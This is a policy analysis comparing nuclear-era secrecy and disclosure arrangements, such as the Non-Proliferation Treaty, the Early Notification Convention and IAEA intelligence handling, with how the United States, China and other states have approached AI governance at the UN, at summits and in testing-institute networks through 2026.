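Washington and Moscow also worked together to stop other countries getting the bomb, as in the collusion model. In August 1967, as joint chairs of an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Articles I and II, the core of the drafts, contained the ban on transfers that the two had already agreed on and a matching promise by other parties not to acquire nuclear weapons. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet settled who would inspect western Europe's nuclear plants.

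Mexico, one of the governments that objected, pressed for the disarmament commitment and a stronger promise of civilian help. The disarmament commitment became a binding duty under Article VI to negotiate in good faith, and Article IV committed all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. Italy objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, and the final text left its extension to a conference after 25 years. Non-nuclear states could also call for a review every five years. They did not get a timetable for disarmament, a guarantee in the treaty itself against nuclear attack, or any weapon secrets, which Article I forbade passing on.

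Non-nuclear states also had secrets to protect. West German industry feared that inspectors would pass its methods to foreign competitors. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspection, so that their companies would face the same risk. The standard inspection agreement that followed requires the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, to protect any commercial secrets it learns.

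### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after alarms at a Swedish power station had revealed that something was wrong. Five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986), which came into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counted 133 parties to it, including four international organisations.

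Article 1 requires a warning when an accident meets two conditions. It must involve a listed facility or activity, and it must cause, or be likely to cause, a release that could cross a border and matter for another country's radiological safety. The list leaves out nuclear weapons but includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on a plain reading covers reactors in warships. It also includes fuel plants, waste stores, the transport of fuel and waste, civilian uses of radioactive isotopes, and isotopes that power spacecraft.

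The duty to tell everyone works in two stages, because the responsible state warns those in danger and the agency tells the rest.

| Recipient | What it learns | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| States that the accident affects or may affect, and the IAEA | Immediately, the nature, time and place of the accident. Promptly afterwards, details that help to limit the harm | Compulsory for the responsible state (Article 2) |
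| Other parties and IAEA members | The first notice, and the details on request | Compulsory for the agency (Article 4) |
| Anyone, after an accident outside the list, such as one with a weapon | Whatever the responsible state chooses to report | Voluntary (Article 3) |

Article 5 specifies the details, which include the cause as far as the state knows it, the amount and make-up of the release, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures. A neighbouring country needs these facts to decide whether to close schools or destroy milk, and they reveal little about how to build a reactor. A state may also provide details in confidence, which limits how others can use them.

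Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents outside the list, but they don't have to. All five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. The duty to warn covers plutonium from a fuel plant but not from a broken warhead, though both could harm a neighbour. Military secrecy explains why these governments left weapons out better than dislike of international rules does, because they accepted the same duty for their reactors.

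The governments resisted outside enforcement. Article 11 of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident lets one party take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but it lets states opt out, and the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all opted out when they signed. The state that has the accident is also the first to judge whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which later research traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its plants were the source. The amounts were small enough that the duty to report may not have applied, but other governments could not determine that without knowing what had happened.

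The convention is still the best nuclear evidence against a strong version of the claim about secrets. Within months, rivals agreed in a broad forum to share facts about a catastrophic danger. The case was unusually easy, because the facts were of little use to an attacker and radiation carried by the wind could reveal an accident that a government hadn't reported.

### The disclosure dilemma

Nuclear powers also keep secrets about other countries' weapons programmes. In 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading them about its secret nuclear work. They recognised that publishing the evidence would help build international pressure, but they kept it to themselves. *Secrets in Global Governance* explains such decisions (Carnegie and Carson, 2020).

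Their disclosure dilemma arises when a state would both gain and lose by revealing evidence that another state has broken a rule. It gains by proving the violation, which they call an incrimination benefit, and loses because others change their behaviour once they see the evidence, which they call an adaptation cost. For example, a government that learns from a published photograph that a satellite is watching a site can move its work underground. A state stays silent if it has nothing to gain, and publishes if it has something to gain and nothing to lose. If it would both gain and lose, it usually withholds the evidence.

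During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States won a great deal of support by releasing photographs of Soviet missiles. But in 1963 a damage assessment circulated by the director of the CIA concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

A government could remove the sensitive details and announce only its conclusions. Carnegie and Carson argue that this often fails because the details make the evidence useful, and without them an accuser with an interest in the outcome looks untrustworthy. The government could instead share the details only with its friends, but they may be too few. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a suspected nuclear programme, yet need the votes of countries such as Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

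Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organisation that can keep secrets. A state gives its evidence to a few officials there, specialists check it against inspections and other sources, and the organisation publishes its conclusions without the sensitive details. The organisation needs secure storage, rules about who may read what, penalties for leaks and a reputation for impartiality. Almost half of the 106 organisations in their sample have some procedure of this kind.

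The system for protecting evidence doesn't have to be perfect. One official said that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but the protection still kept out most other governments. That may be good enough when the evidence concerns Syria, but it is much less useful when Washington wants to hide something from Beijing, because the one government it needs to keep out is a major cyber power.

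After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uncovered a large nuclear weapons programme that Iraq had hidden from them. In Onderco's *Oral History Interview with Hans Blix* (2016), Blix, who led the agency at the time, attributed the reforms it began in 1993 to that experience. The agency came to rely more on information from outside its own inspections, most of it public but some of it secret, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012).

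*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) compares the periods before and after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) improved its protection of intelligence. It uses new data on what governments gave the agency, drawn from sources including declassified CIA papers and IAEA documents. The book version covers 14 countries suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, in various years between 1970 and 2015. Better protection led governments to share more intelligence with the agency and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

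The direction of the result is plausible, but the sample is small. Only six of the 14 cases extend beyond 1993: Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. Israel and Pakistan were American partners for much of the time, and Carnegie and Carson expect governments to protect their friends, so the evidence that better protection of secrets leads the United States to share more intelligence comes mainly from four adversaries. The reform also coincided with the end of the Cold War. Carnegie and Carson argue that the end of the Cold War made the reform politically possible, but it could also have increased sharing directly.

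The evidence from individual cases is mixed. In February 1993, Blix showed the IAEA's board American satellite images of suspected waste sites in North Korea, which fits the theory well. But the United States did not brief the agency about Syria's suspected reactor until April 2008, seven months after Israeli aircraft had destroyed it.

Evidence from other organisations supports the explanation. The United States at first withheld intelligence from the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect such intelligence, the United States shared important material that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. Carnegie and Carson also tested the theory on trade disputes and foreign investment, where the secrets belong mostly to companies.

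Using intelligence can damage the organisation that receives it. In 2012 someone leaked a graph connected with the IAEA's inquiry into Iran to the Associated Press. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned that careless checking or handling of such material would seriously compromise the agency's credibility. Russia objected to "intelligence-driven" inspections. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence services and inspectors, but considers it essential for verifying arms control.

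When an international organisation can keep intelligence secret, the states with the best intelligence also gain the power to choose whose violations it learns about. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) argues that publicity can weaken the rules against nuclear weapons by revealing how many states break them and how threatening the violators are. A government might therefore keep a violation quiet even if publishing the evidence would put none of its sources at risk.

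Other countries most need evidence about dangers in the leading states' own AI systems, and the theory is least helpful for obtaining it. A government gains nothing by incriminating itself or a friend, so Carnegie and Carson expect it to withhold such evidence however well an agency protects secrets. An AI agency built like the IAEA might receive American intelligence about a secret Chinese data centre, and Chinese intelligence about an American one. It would probably learn much less about accidents from the governments responsible for them, unless they had a separate duty to report them, like the one in the Early Notification Convention.

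### Satellites, nuclear security and encryption

Rivals and wary partners have sometimes worked together on sensitive technology by agreeing in advance which parts to share. Intelsat, an American-led consortium, began building the first global network of communications satellites in 1964. Its engineers taught other countries in detail how to build and run ground stations, down to which reference books to keep. By 1979 the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania were using Intelsat stations. The United States withheld launch technology, which could also be used for ballistic missiles, and for nearly two decades all of Intelsat's satellites were launched from Florida.

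This worked partly because the United States was years ahead and could therefore be generous. It held about 60% of the votes under the interim arrangement, and its share later fell to 40%. Withholding launchers also had a drawback, because France developed its own rather than depend on American ones.

American and Chinese nuclear scientists had a riskier relationship. Between 1994 and 1998 they exchanged visits and held workshops on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Officials approved the topics beforehand, and the American side checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors and coached its own scientists on handling sensitive questions. The scientists built a demonstration storage site in Beijing with American cameras, locks and barcodes. But a Chinese institute declined a proposed seismic experiment because the results might have revealed the power of past Chinese tests. American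 officials never granted a Chinese request for help with older versions of the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. They were unsure how to explain the locks without revealing too much about American weapons.

Domestic politics ended the programme. In 1999 a congressional report alleged that China had used the exchanges for large-scale espionage. Later assessments rejected many of its claims, but the planned follow-up projects never took place.

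A parallel programme between the United States and Russia, which ran from 1994 to 2005, partly resolved the trade-off between transparency and security. To confirm that a container held weapons plutonium, an inspector would normally measure its radiation, but a full measurement also reveals the plutonium's age, mass and composition. The programme's scientists therefore put a barrier between the detector and the inspector, a device that compared the measurement with an agreed threshold and displayed only yes or no. It shut down if it detected tampering. They demonstrated it at Los Alamos in 2000, but no treaty has used it, so nobody knows whether it would have survived years of suspicion between the two governments.

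Encryption is a weaker example of cooperation between rivals, because the participants came mostly from the United States and friendly countries. In 1997 the American standards agency, NIST, invited anyone to propose a new method of scrambling data. Cryptographers from 12 countries submitted 15 designs, and researchers examining them publicly found successful attacks on five. The winner, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard and spread through banking and telecommunications. Its security depends on secret keys, so publishing the method let experts find faults without letting attackers read encrypted data.

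Another standard shows the danger of trusting a powerful participant. The National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, promoted a random-number generator called Dual EC through NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. Whoever had chosen the generator's starting values could predict its output and read messages that relied on it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed the agency's role in 2013. In 2015 the network company Juniper reported that an unknown intruder had changed one of those values in Juniper's products and could then decrypt customers' traffic. Non-leading states might reasonably want to examine any AI safety tool that a leading state gives them, even when it comes through an international body.

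### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Under the 1946 Act, the US government owned the country's fissile material and controlled research on it, so officials usually knew an atomic secret before they had to decide whom to tell. AI companies may know about a dangerous ability or an escaped agent weeks before any official does, but a duty to warn is still possible. The Early Notification Convention covers accidents at facilities belonging to "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction, and many reactors belong to electricity companies. But the convention relies on governments being able to make those companies report to them first.

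AI is also much easier to copy. A stolen bomb design was of limited use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which took large factories and years of work to produce. Stolen model weights already contain the abilities the developer paid to create, and the thief needs only enough computers to run them. A leak of weights, or of a method for making a model dangerous, may therefore do more harm than the nuclear record suggests. The record is a better guide to the effects of warnings that give no technical details, since these help an attacker little in either field.

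Nuclear inspectors can count kilograms of fissile material and look for the plants that make it. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. AI has no comparable threshold. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material, but they also run search engines and weather forecasts, and someone who copies a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. Radiation detectors at a border can't pick up an AI agent, so a government that says nothing about one has less reason to expect its neighbours to find out.

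## What the mandates, votes and summits of broad forums leave out

The compulsory duties in the Early Notification Convention do not cover nuclear weapons. The main international texts on AI similarly leave out military uses, and some also leave out national security. The leading states may have wanted these exclusions to protect their secrets, but European governments asked for some of them, and most of the recorded votes were on texts that would not have forced any state to reveal anything.

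### The words that exclude military uses

Four texts matter most here. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI without a vote (*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*, 2024). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature that September, and the United States signed it. The EU passed its AI Act the same year. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the General Assembly's resolution 79/325, set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

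| Text | Operative words | What it still covers |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution on safe AI (78/265) | Refers to AI systems "in the non-military domain" | Civilian AI and its dangers |
| Council of Europe convention | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope"; a party "shall not be required to apply" it to protecting national security | Civilian AI, plus security work if a party chooses |
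| EU AI Act | Exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Civilian systems and systems with mixed uses |
| General Assembly resolution on the panel and dialogue (79/325) | Both bodies are "limited to the non-military domain" | Civilian AI and its dangers |

The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 keeps national defence out of its remit, so the negotiators of its AI convention could not have covered defence. They could have required parties to cover national security, but they let each party leave out its national security activities if it conducts them in line with international law.

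The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, exempted only military systems. National governments extended the exemption to defence and national security during the negotiations, and France pressed especially hard for this. The EU treaties already reserve national security to each member state, and governments did not want Brussels supervising their intelligence services. These states, which were not leading AI powers, wanted to protect their freedom of action from a higher authority rather than hide a capability from a rival.

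At the UN, the limit to non-military AI became stricter over successive drafts of the General Assembly resolution. The second draft only described the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the two new bodies, as dealing with the non-military domain. In the third draft, which Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* dates to 24 June 2025, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth draft, of 17 July, extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final resolution kept that wording. Under the June version, a panel member could still have argued that the limit described the resolution's subject and did not bind the panel's research, but the July version ruled this out.

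The published drafts do not name the governments behind each change. The United States, China and Russia probably did not object much, since each has proposed a UN text on AI that leaves out military uses. China's was a 2024 resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. According to the American Society of International Law, it does not address military applications.

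Some civil society groups objected. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. Conversely, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, adopted in December 2024, "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". If a company's general-purpose model turned out to be able to disable power stations, diplomats on the civilian track could discuss how the company should test it, and diplomats on the UN's military track could discuss how armies should use it. Neither group would have a clear mandate to discuss how the company's model creates a military problem.

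Even so, the exclusion is too narrow to explain why leading states say little about catastrophic risk at the UN. A commercial model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, or an agent that escapes from its developer, falls within the dialogue's first theme, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The scientific panel's first report, in July 2026, described biosecurity risks and how methods for controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' abilities. A government could report an accident in a civilian laboratory to the dialogue without going outside its mandate.

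The resolution asks the panel to analyse "existing research" and gives it no power to demand unpublished test results. The dialogue meets for at most two days a year and produces a summary by its co-chairs. Carnegie and Carson recommend procedures for receiving confidential information, but the resolution sets up none for either body. A leading state willing to share something sensitive with the UN would therefore have no safe way to do so through the panel or the dialogue.

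### Votes in the General Assembly

The United States voted against every text in this table. The December 2025 counts come from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the last row from its account of the February meeting.

| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Not against |
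| AI in the military domain, 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
| Autonomous weapons, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained |
| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | Against | For |

The UN's account of the vote on nuclear command lists only the states that voted against. China is not among them, so it may have voted in favour, abstained or not voted. For the vote on military AI, the account also lists the states that abstained. China is on neither list, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

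The resolution on nuclear command demanded that humans keep control over the whole of a country's nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including any AI in them. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. Six of the nine have nuclear weapons, so opposition matched possession of nuclear weapons much more closely than leadership in AI. Nuclear command systems are among states' most closely guarded secrets, but the resolution provided for no inspections. In 2022, France, Britain and the United States had already promised that humans would stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the breadth of the new demand, which covered communications equipment as well as the decision to launch, or to the preamble, which presents total elimination of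 nuclear weapons as the only guarantee against their use.

The resolution on military AI asked for much less. It set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to all states and to companies, academics and civil society. A government could have attended without revealing anything. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes both this resolution and the one on nuclear command as calls for greater international scrutiny. A state can dislike scrutiny in principle even when a particular meeting doesn't threaten its secrets.

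The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention, but against its 2025 one. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, think that the change of administration and rising geopolitical tension probably contributed, along with objections to particular wording. The 2025 resolution was milder in one respect, because it only encouraged further exchanges, while the 2024 one ordered two days of consultations in New York. If the United States had been acting on a fear of leaks, it should have opposed the 2024 text more strongly, so the reversal fits the domestic politics explanation much better.

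The leading states agree on some of the substance. In the expert talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Bruun and colleagues report, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion. Most other states wanted to drop it, because keeping it might exempt weapons that only injured people or destroyed objects from any rules. China and the United States were jointly limiting what a future agreement could cover, but this would help preserve their freedom to use weapons. The talks work by consensus, and the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they ended in November 2026 with no firm commitment to restrict the weapons. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) put much of the blame on Moscow. Russia trains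 none of the most capable models, so its resistance shows that a broad forum can stall for reasons unrelated to the leading AI states' secrets.

### Why Washington opposed a panel that only reads published research

The Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025 without a vote. Six months later the United States demanded a vote on the list of the panel's 40 members, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against the list. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Inquirer.

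The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should not try to regulate technologies that would determine "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", and should return to its core missions, beginning with international peace and security. Yet two months earlier her government had opposed three resolutions on AI from the Assembly committee that handles peace and security.

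Her mention of strategic competition gives her objection a security element, but the panel seems unlikely to expose any secrets. It summarises existing research, is not allowed to recommend policies, and can have no more than two members of the same nationality. Dislike of outside regulation explains the vote better, even though the panel cannot make rules. Washington may be looking further ahead, because a scientific report can help justify rules that another body writes later. The co-chairs of the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, are supposed to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

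Votes in broad forums can have little to do with secrets, as a UN committee vote in late November 2026 shows. Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, proposed a resolution on the UN's role in governing non-military AI, and the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies. The EU complained that it was an attempt to influence the review of UN digital policy before governments had discussed it. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money to help poor countries attend the next dialogue. Most of the 57 opponents were states outside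 the leading AI powers that had supported the scientific panel in February.

### Three summits on military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits outside the UN on responsible military use of AI. The summits' texts are not binding, and each government decides whether to endorse them.

| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
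| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Declaration of 20 points | 35 of the 85 countries present | No | No |

The figures for 2024 and 2026 are from Pande's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (2026). Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that the Spanish declaration covered matters such as human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. An army could do all of this without telling anyone which models it uses.

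American support ended after a change of president, as it did on autonomous weapons, but China had the same leader at all three summits, so a new government cannot explain why its support ended. The blueprint was more specific than the call to action, and Beijing may have been content with general principles but unwilling to endorse practical steps. It may also have disliked joining a process run by American allies. The endorsements alone are not enough to determine which reason mattered. But 48 other countries at A Coruña also declined to sign, so the reluctance was not limited to the countries with the most advanced AI to keep secret.

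Many governments have yet to form a detailed view on military AI. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on the subject in 2025, only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI only in December 2024. Until then, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, governments discussed the subject in smaller groups outside the UN.

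### Who chose the agenda in Geneva

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The United States had skipped the launch event in New York the previous September, so sending working-level officials was a small step towards taking part. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, the US speaker in Geneva, Katie Strickland, argued that companies often understand the development of AI better than governments do, and that governments should treat industry as a full partner. Her argument is consistent with the view that companies hold many of the important facts, but it would also be convenient for a government that wanted to say little.

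The best evidence that non-leading states chose an agenda with little room for catastrophic risk is the consultation in which governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first. But the questionnaire, as reproduced in the OECD's reply (2026), asked each respondent to pick up to four priorities from the themes in the founding resolution. A government could choose both capacity-building and safety, so the ranking does not show that governments rejected safety. Respondents also had no military theme to choose, because the resolution was limited to civilian AI. The UN's launch statement, published by IT-Online, gives the order of the priorities but not the number of votes for each.

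"Governments" also includes the leading states. At the meeting that appointed the scientific panel, China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries with which China aligns itself, had demanded the same in negotiations on the founding resolution. According to Global Partners Digital, the bloc was refusing to support the draft in June 2025 and wanted it to do more to help developing countries write their own AI policies. The UN reported that when the Assembly adopted the final text, the bloc said it had been flexible but would not compromise on "core priorities", including capacity-building.

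Poorer countries shaped the agenda, with support from one of the two leading states, and they had good reasons to do so. The scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. A government without computers or specialists can do little with a technical warning about a frontier model.

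But safety was on the programme in Geneva, where one of the four thematic sessions covered "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The EU also called for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. If other countries' priorities were the main obstacle, we would expect the leading states to have used that session to offer information that nobody else had. The American speech concentrated on adoption. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs found agreement: the benefits of AI, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of them includes a request for the leading states to disclose capabilities or report accidents. The agenda probably weakened the demand for this information, and the leading states did not volunteer it.

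The UN Security Council, where both leading states have permanent seats, is not bound by the dialogue's restriction and has discussed security without difficulty. It held formal meetings on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, convened by Britain, the United States and South Korea. In November 2026 Frederick Humphries of Microsoft publicly told the Council that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered software weakness into a working attack. That figure helps defenders judge how quickly they must act while giving attackers almost no help.

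### What China supports and what it discloses

China has backed the UN processes on civilian AI more consistently than the United States. It voted for the scientific panel, and in July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it presented as a way to carry out the Global Digital Compact. China and Zambia also lead a group of countries that meets to discuss capacity-building.

China has also set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, and the signing followed in July 2026. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion whose participants were doubtful about the organization. They noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and saw more display than clear commitments.

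None of this has required China to reveal what its own most capable systems can do. The action plan calls for countries to share information about AI safety risks and develop emergency responses, but it does not require them to report anything. At the July 2026 meetings in Geneva, a Chinese state research institute invited organisations around the world to pool their methods of testing models. Shared methods could help other countries test Chinese models, but the invitation does not commit anyone to publishing dangerous results.

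China's support is also strongest where the mandate excludes military matters. China abstained in voting on autonomous weapons and declined to endorse the texts of the 2024 and 2026 summits on military AI. A government can easily support a forum that doesn't cover its military, and China gains goodwill among developing countries by doing so while the United States stays away. Secrecy could be part of the reason, but the diplomatic advantage is enough to explain the pattern.

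Chinese companies have disclosed far more than Chinese diplomats have. When a company releases an open-weight model, any government with enough computers can examine its abilities and look for weaknesses in its safeguards. Several participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues thought that China had done more for capacity-building through such releases than through diplomatic commitments. They also saw commercial pressure pushing companies to release models more selectively. Every country, including the United States, can get these open-weight models, so China cannot have considered their capabilities worth keeping secret. China has not opened internal models or military systems to other countries through its UN statements or its new organisation.

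### From Bletchley to Delhi

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on 1 November 2023. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not call on anyone to report specific capabilities.

The next day Britain brought together a smaller group of governments and companies to discuss testing. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU backed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release, including for abilities that threaten national security. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. China had signed the larger group's declaration on the first day, which acknowledged the danger, but it did not join the testing plan.

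Britain and South Korea again held both a leaders' meeting and a wider ministers' meeting at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The same ten countries and the EU adopted a leaders' declaration and promised to work together on the science of AI safety. At the ministers' meeting, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on severe risks. China attended that meeting but did not sign. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, still accepted a limited form of openness by joining 15 other companies in promising to publish how they would manage severe risks from their models.

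For the February 2025 summit in Paris, France renamed the event the AI Action Summit to give more room to the technology's benefits, its energy use and access to it. The official programme left out the summit's scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, and gave companies no clear occasion to report on the promises they had made in Seoul. Sixty-two states, including China, signed the final statement, as did the African Union and the EU. The United States and Britain did not sign. Bruun and colleagues record that researchers worried about catastrophic risk were disappointed, while critics of that focus welcomed the attention to present harms such as bias.

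The shift away from safety began before Donald Trump returned to office, when France, a middle power with its own AI companies to promote, chose the new name in 2024. India, another middle power, went further in the same direction with its AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) describe a move from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. Bletchley had 100 participants, Paris more than 1,000 and Delhi a recorded 600,000. Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation.

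The summit series is the strongest support for the claim that non-leading states prefer other topics. The hosts in Paris and Delhi controlled the programme and used it to talk about opportunity. But a meeting of that size would have been a poor place to share test results anyway, and the governments that wanted to continue the technical work could do so elsewhere.

### The network of testing institutes

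That work passed largely to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and China was not among the founders.

In their first joint exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, performance in several languages and a tendency to invent facts about a document it was given. Llama was an open-weight model, so any country could already download it, and the tests did not cover weapons or hacking. The members wanted to learn why different institutes get different results from the same test, and a public model was well suited to that. Later exercises covered AI agents, including whether they leak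 sensitive data and how well they can carry out cyberattacks.

At about the same time, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for dangerous abilities, including in hacking and biology, before the companies released them. The test by ten members of the network covered ordinary abilities in a model that was already public. Fear of leaks could explain why the more sensitive tests were limited to two close allies. So could the idea that countries learn more when they have something to offer, since Britain had one of the strongest testing teams in the world. But the companies granted the access, and they may have limited it to these two institutes for commercial reasons, regardless of what Washington wanted.

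In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included testing American and foreign models for national security risks and protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. The centre thus became responsible for both of the concerns that might make Washington reluctant to share. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the United States remained a member.

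The *International AI Safety Report* is a useful comparison because it contains only published evidence. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and the United States and China both supported the first edition in January 2025. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, backed the second in February 2026, but the United States did not. Washington was still willing to keep working with a small group on test methods, which could reveal something about its models. A government worried mainly about leaks would more likely do the opposite, since endorsing the report could not reveal anything about its models. Washington's choices make more sense if it wants technical knowledge and objects to a document that others might use to argue for rules.

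### What votes can show about motive

None of the resolutions, declarations and reports that the United States rejected between February 2025 and November 2026 would have made it disclose secrets, so its opposition is poor evidence that it wanted to protect them. The opposition is good evidence that it dislikes outside rules, and the reversals after the 2024 election are good evidence that domestic politics influenced its position. China's votes reveal even less about whether it wanted to protect secrets, because the panel and dialogue it supported had no power to request any.

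But governments vote only on texts that survive negotiation. If a diplomat proposed that the countries hosting frontier developers report dangerous capabilities to the UN, the leading states could have the proposal removed or weakened before a vote. The limit on military subjects in resolution 79/325 became tighter from draft to draft, but the drafts don't show who tightened it. The Council of Europe's negotiators drafted much of their convention in sessions that were closed to civil society at the United States' request. If leading states do protect secrets in broad forums, they probably do it during negotiation, and the voting record would not show it.

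Official explanations are limited evidence of a government's motives, because it has reason to give the most respectable one. A delegate can more easily say that a text duplicates other work than admit that it might expose a weakness. A vote on whether to publish accident summaries without technical detail would be better evidence.

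## How the United States and China came to discuss AI dangers with each other

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in 2024. In 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, but agreed with China on a private channel for AI incidents. If fear of leaks keeps the leading states quiet in large meetings, they would probably be more open with each other in private, at least about dangers they share. So far the two governments have agreed to warn each other, but neither has publicly acknowledged sending a warning.

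### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. According to the White House, the American side raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its side had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

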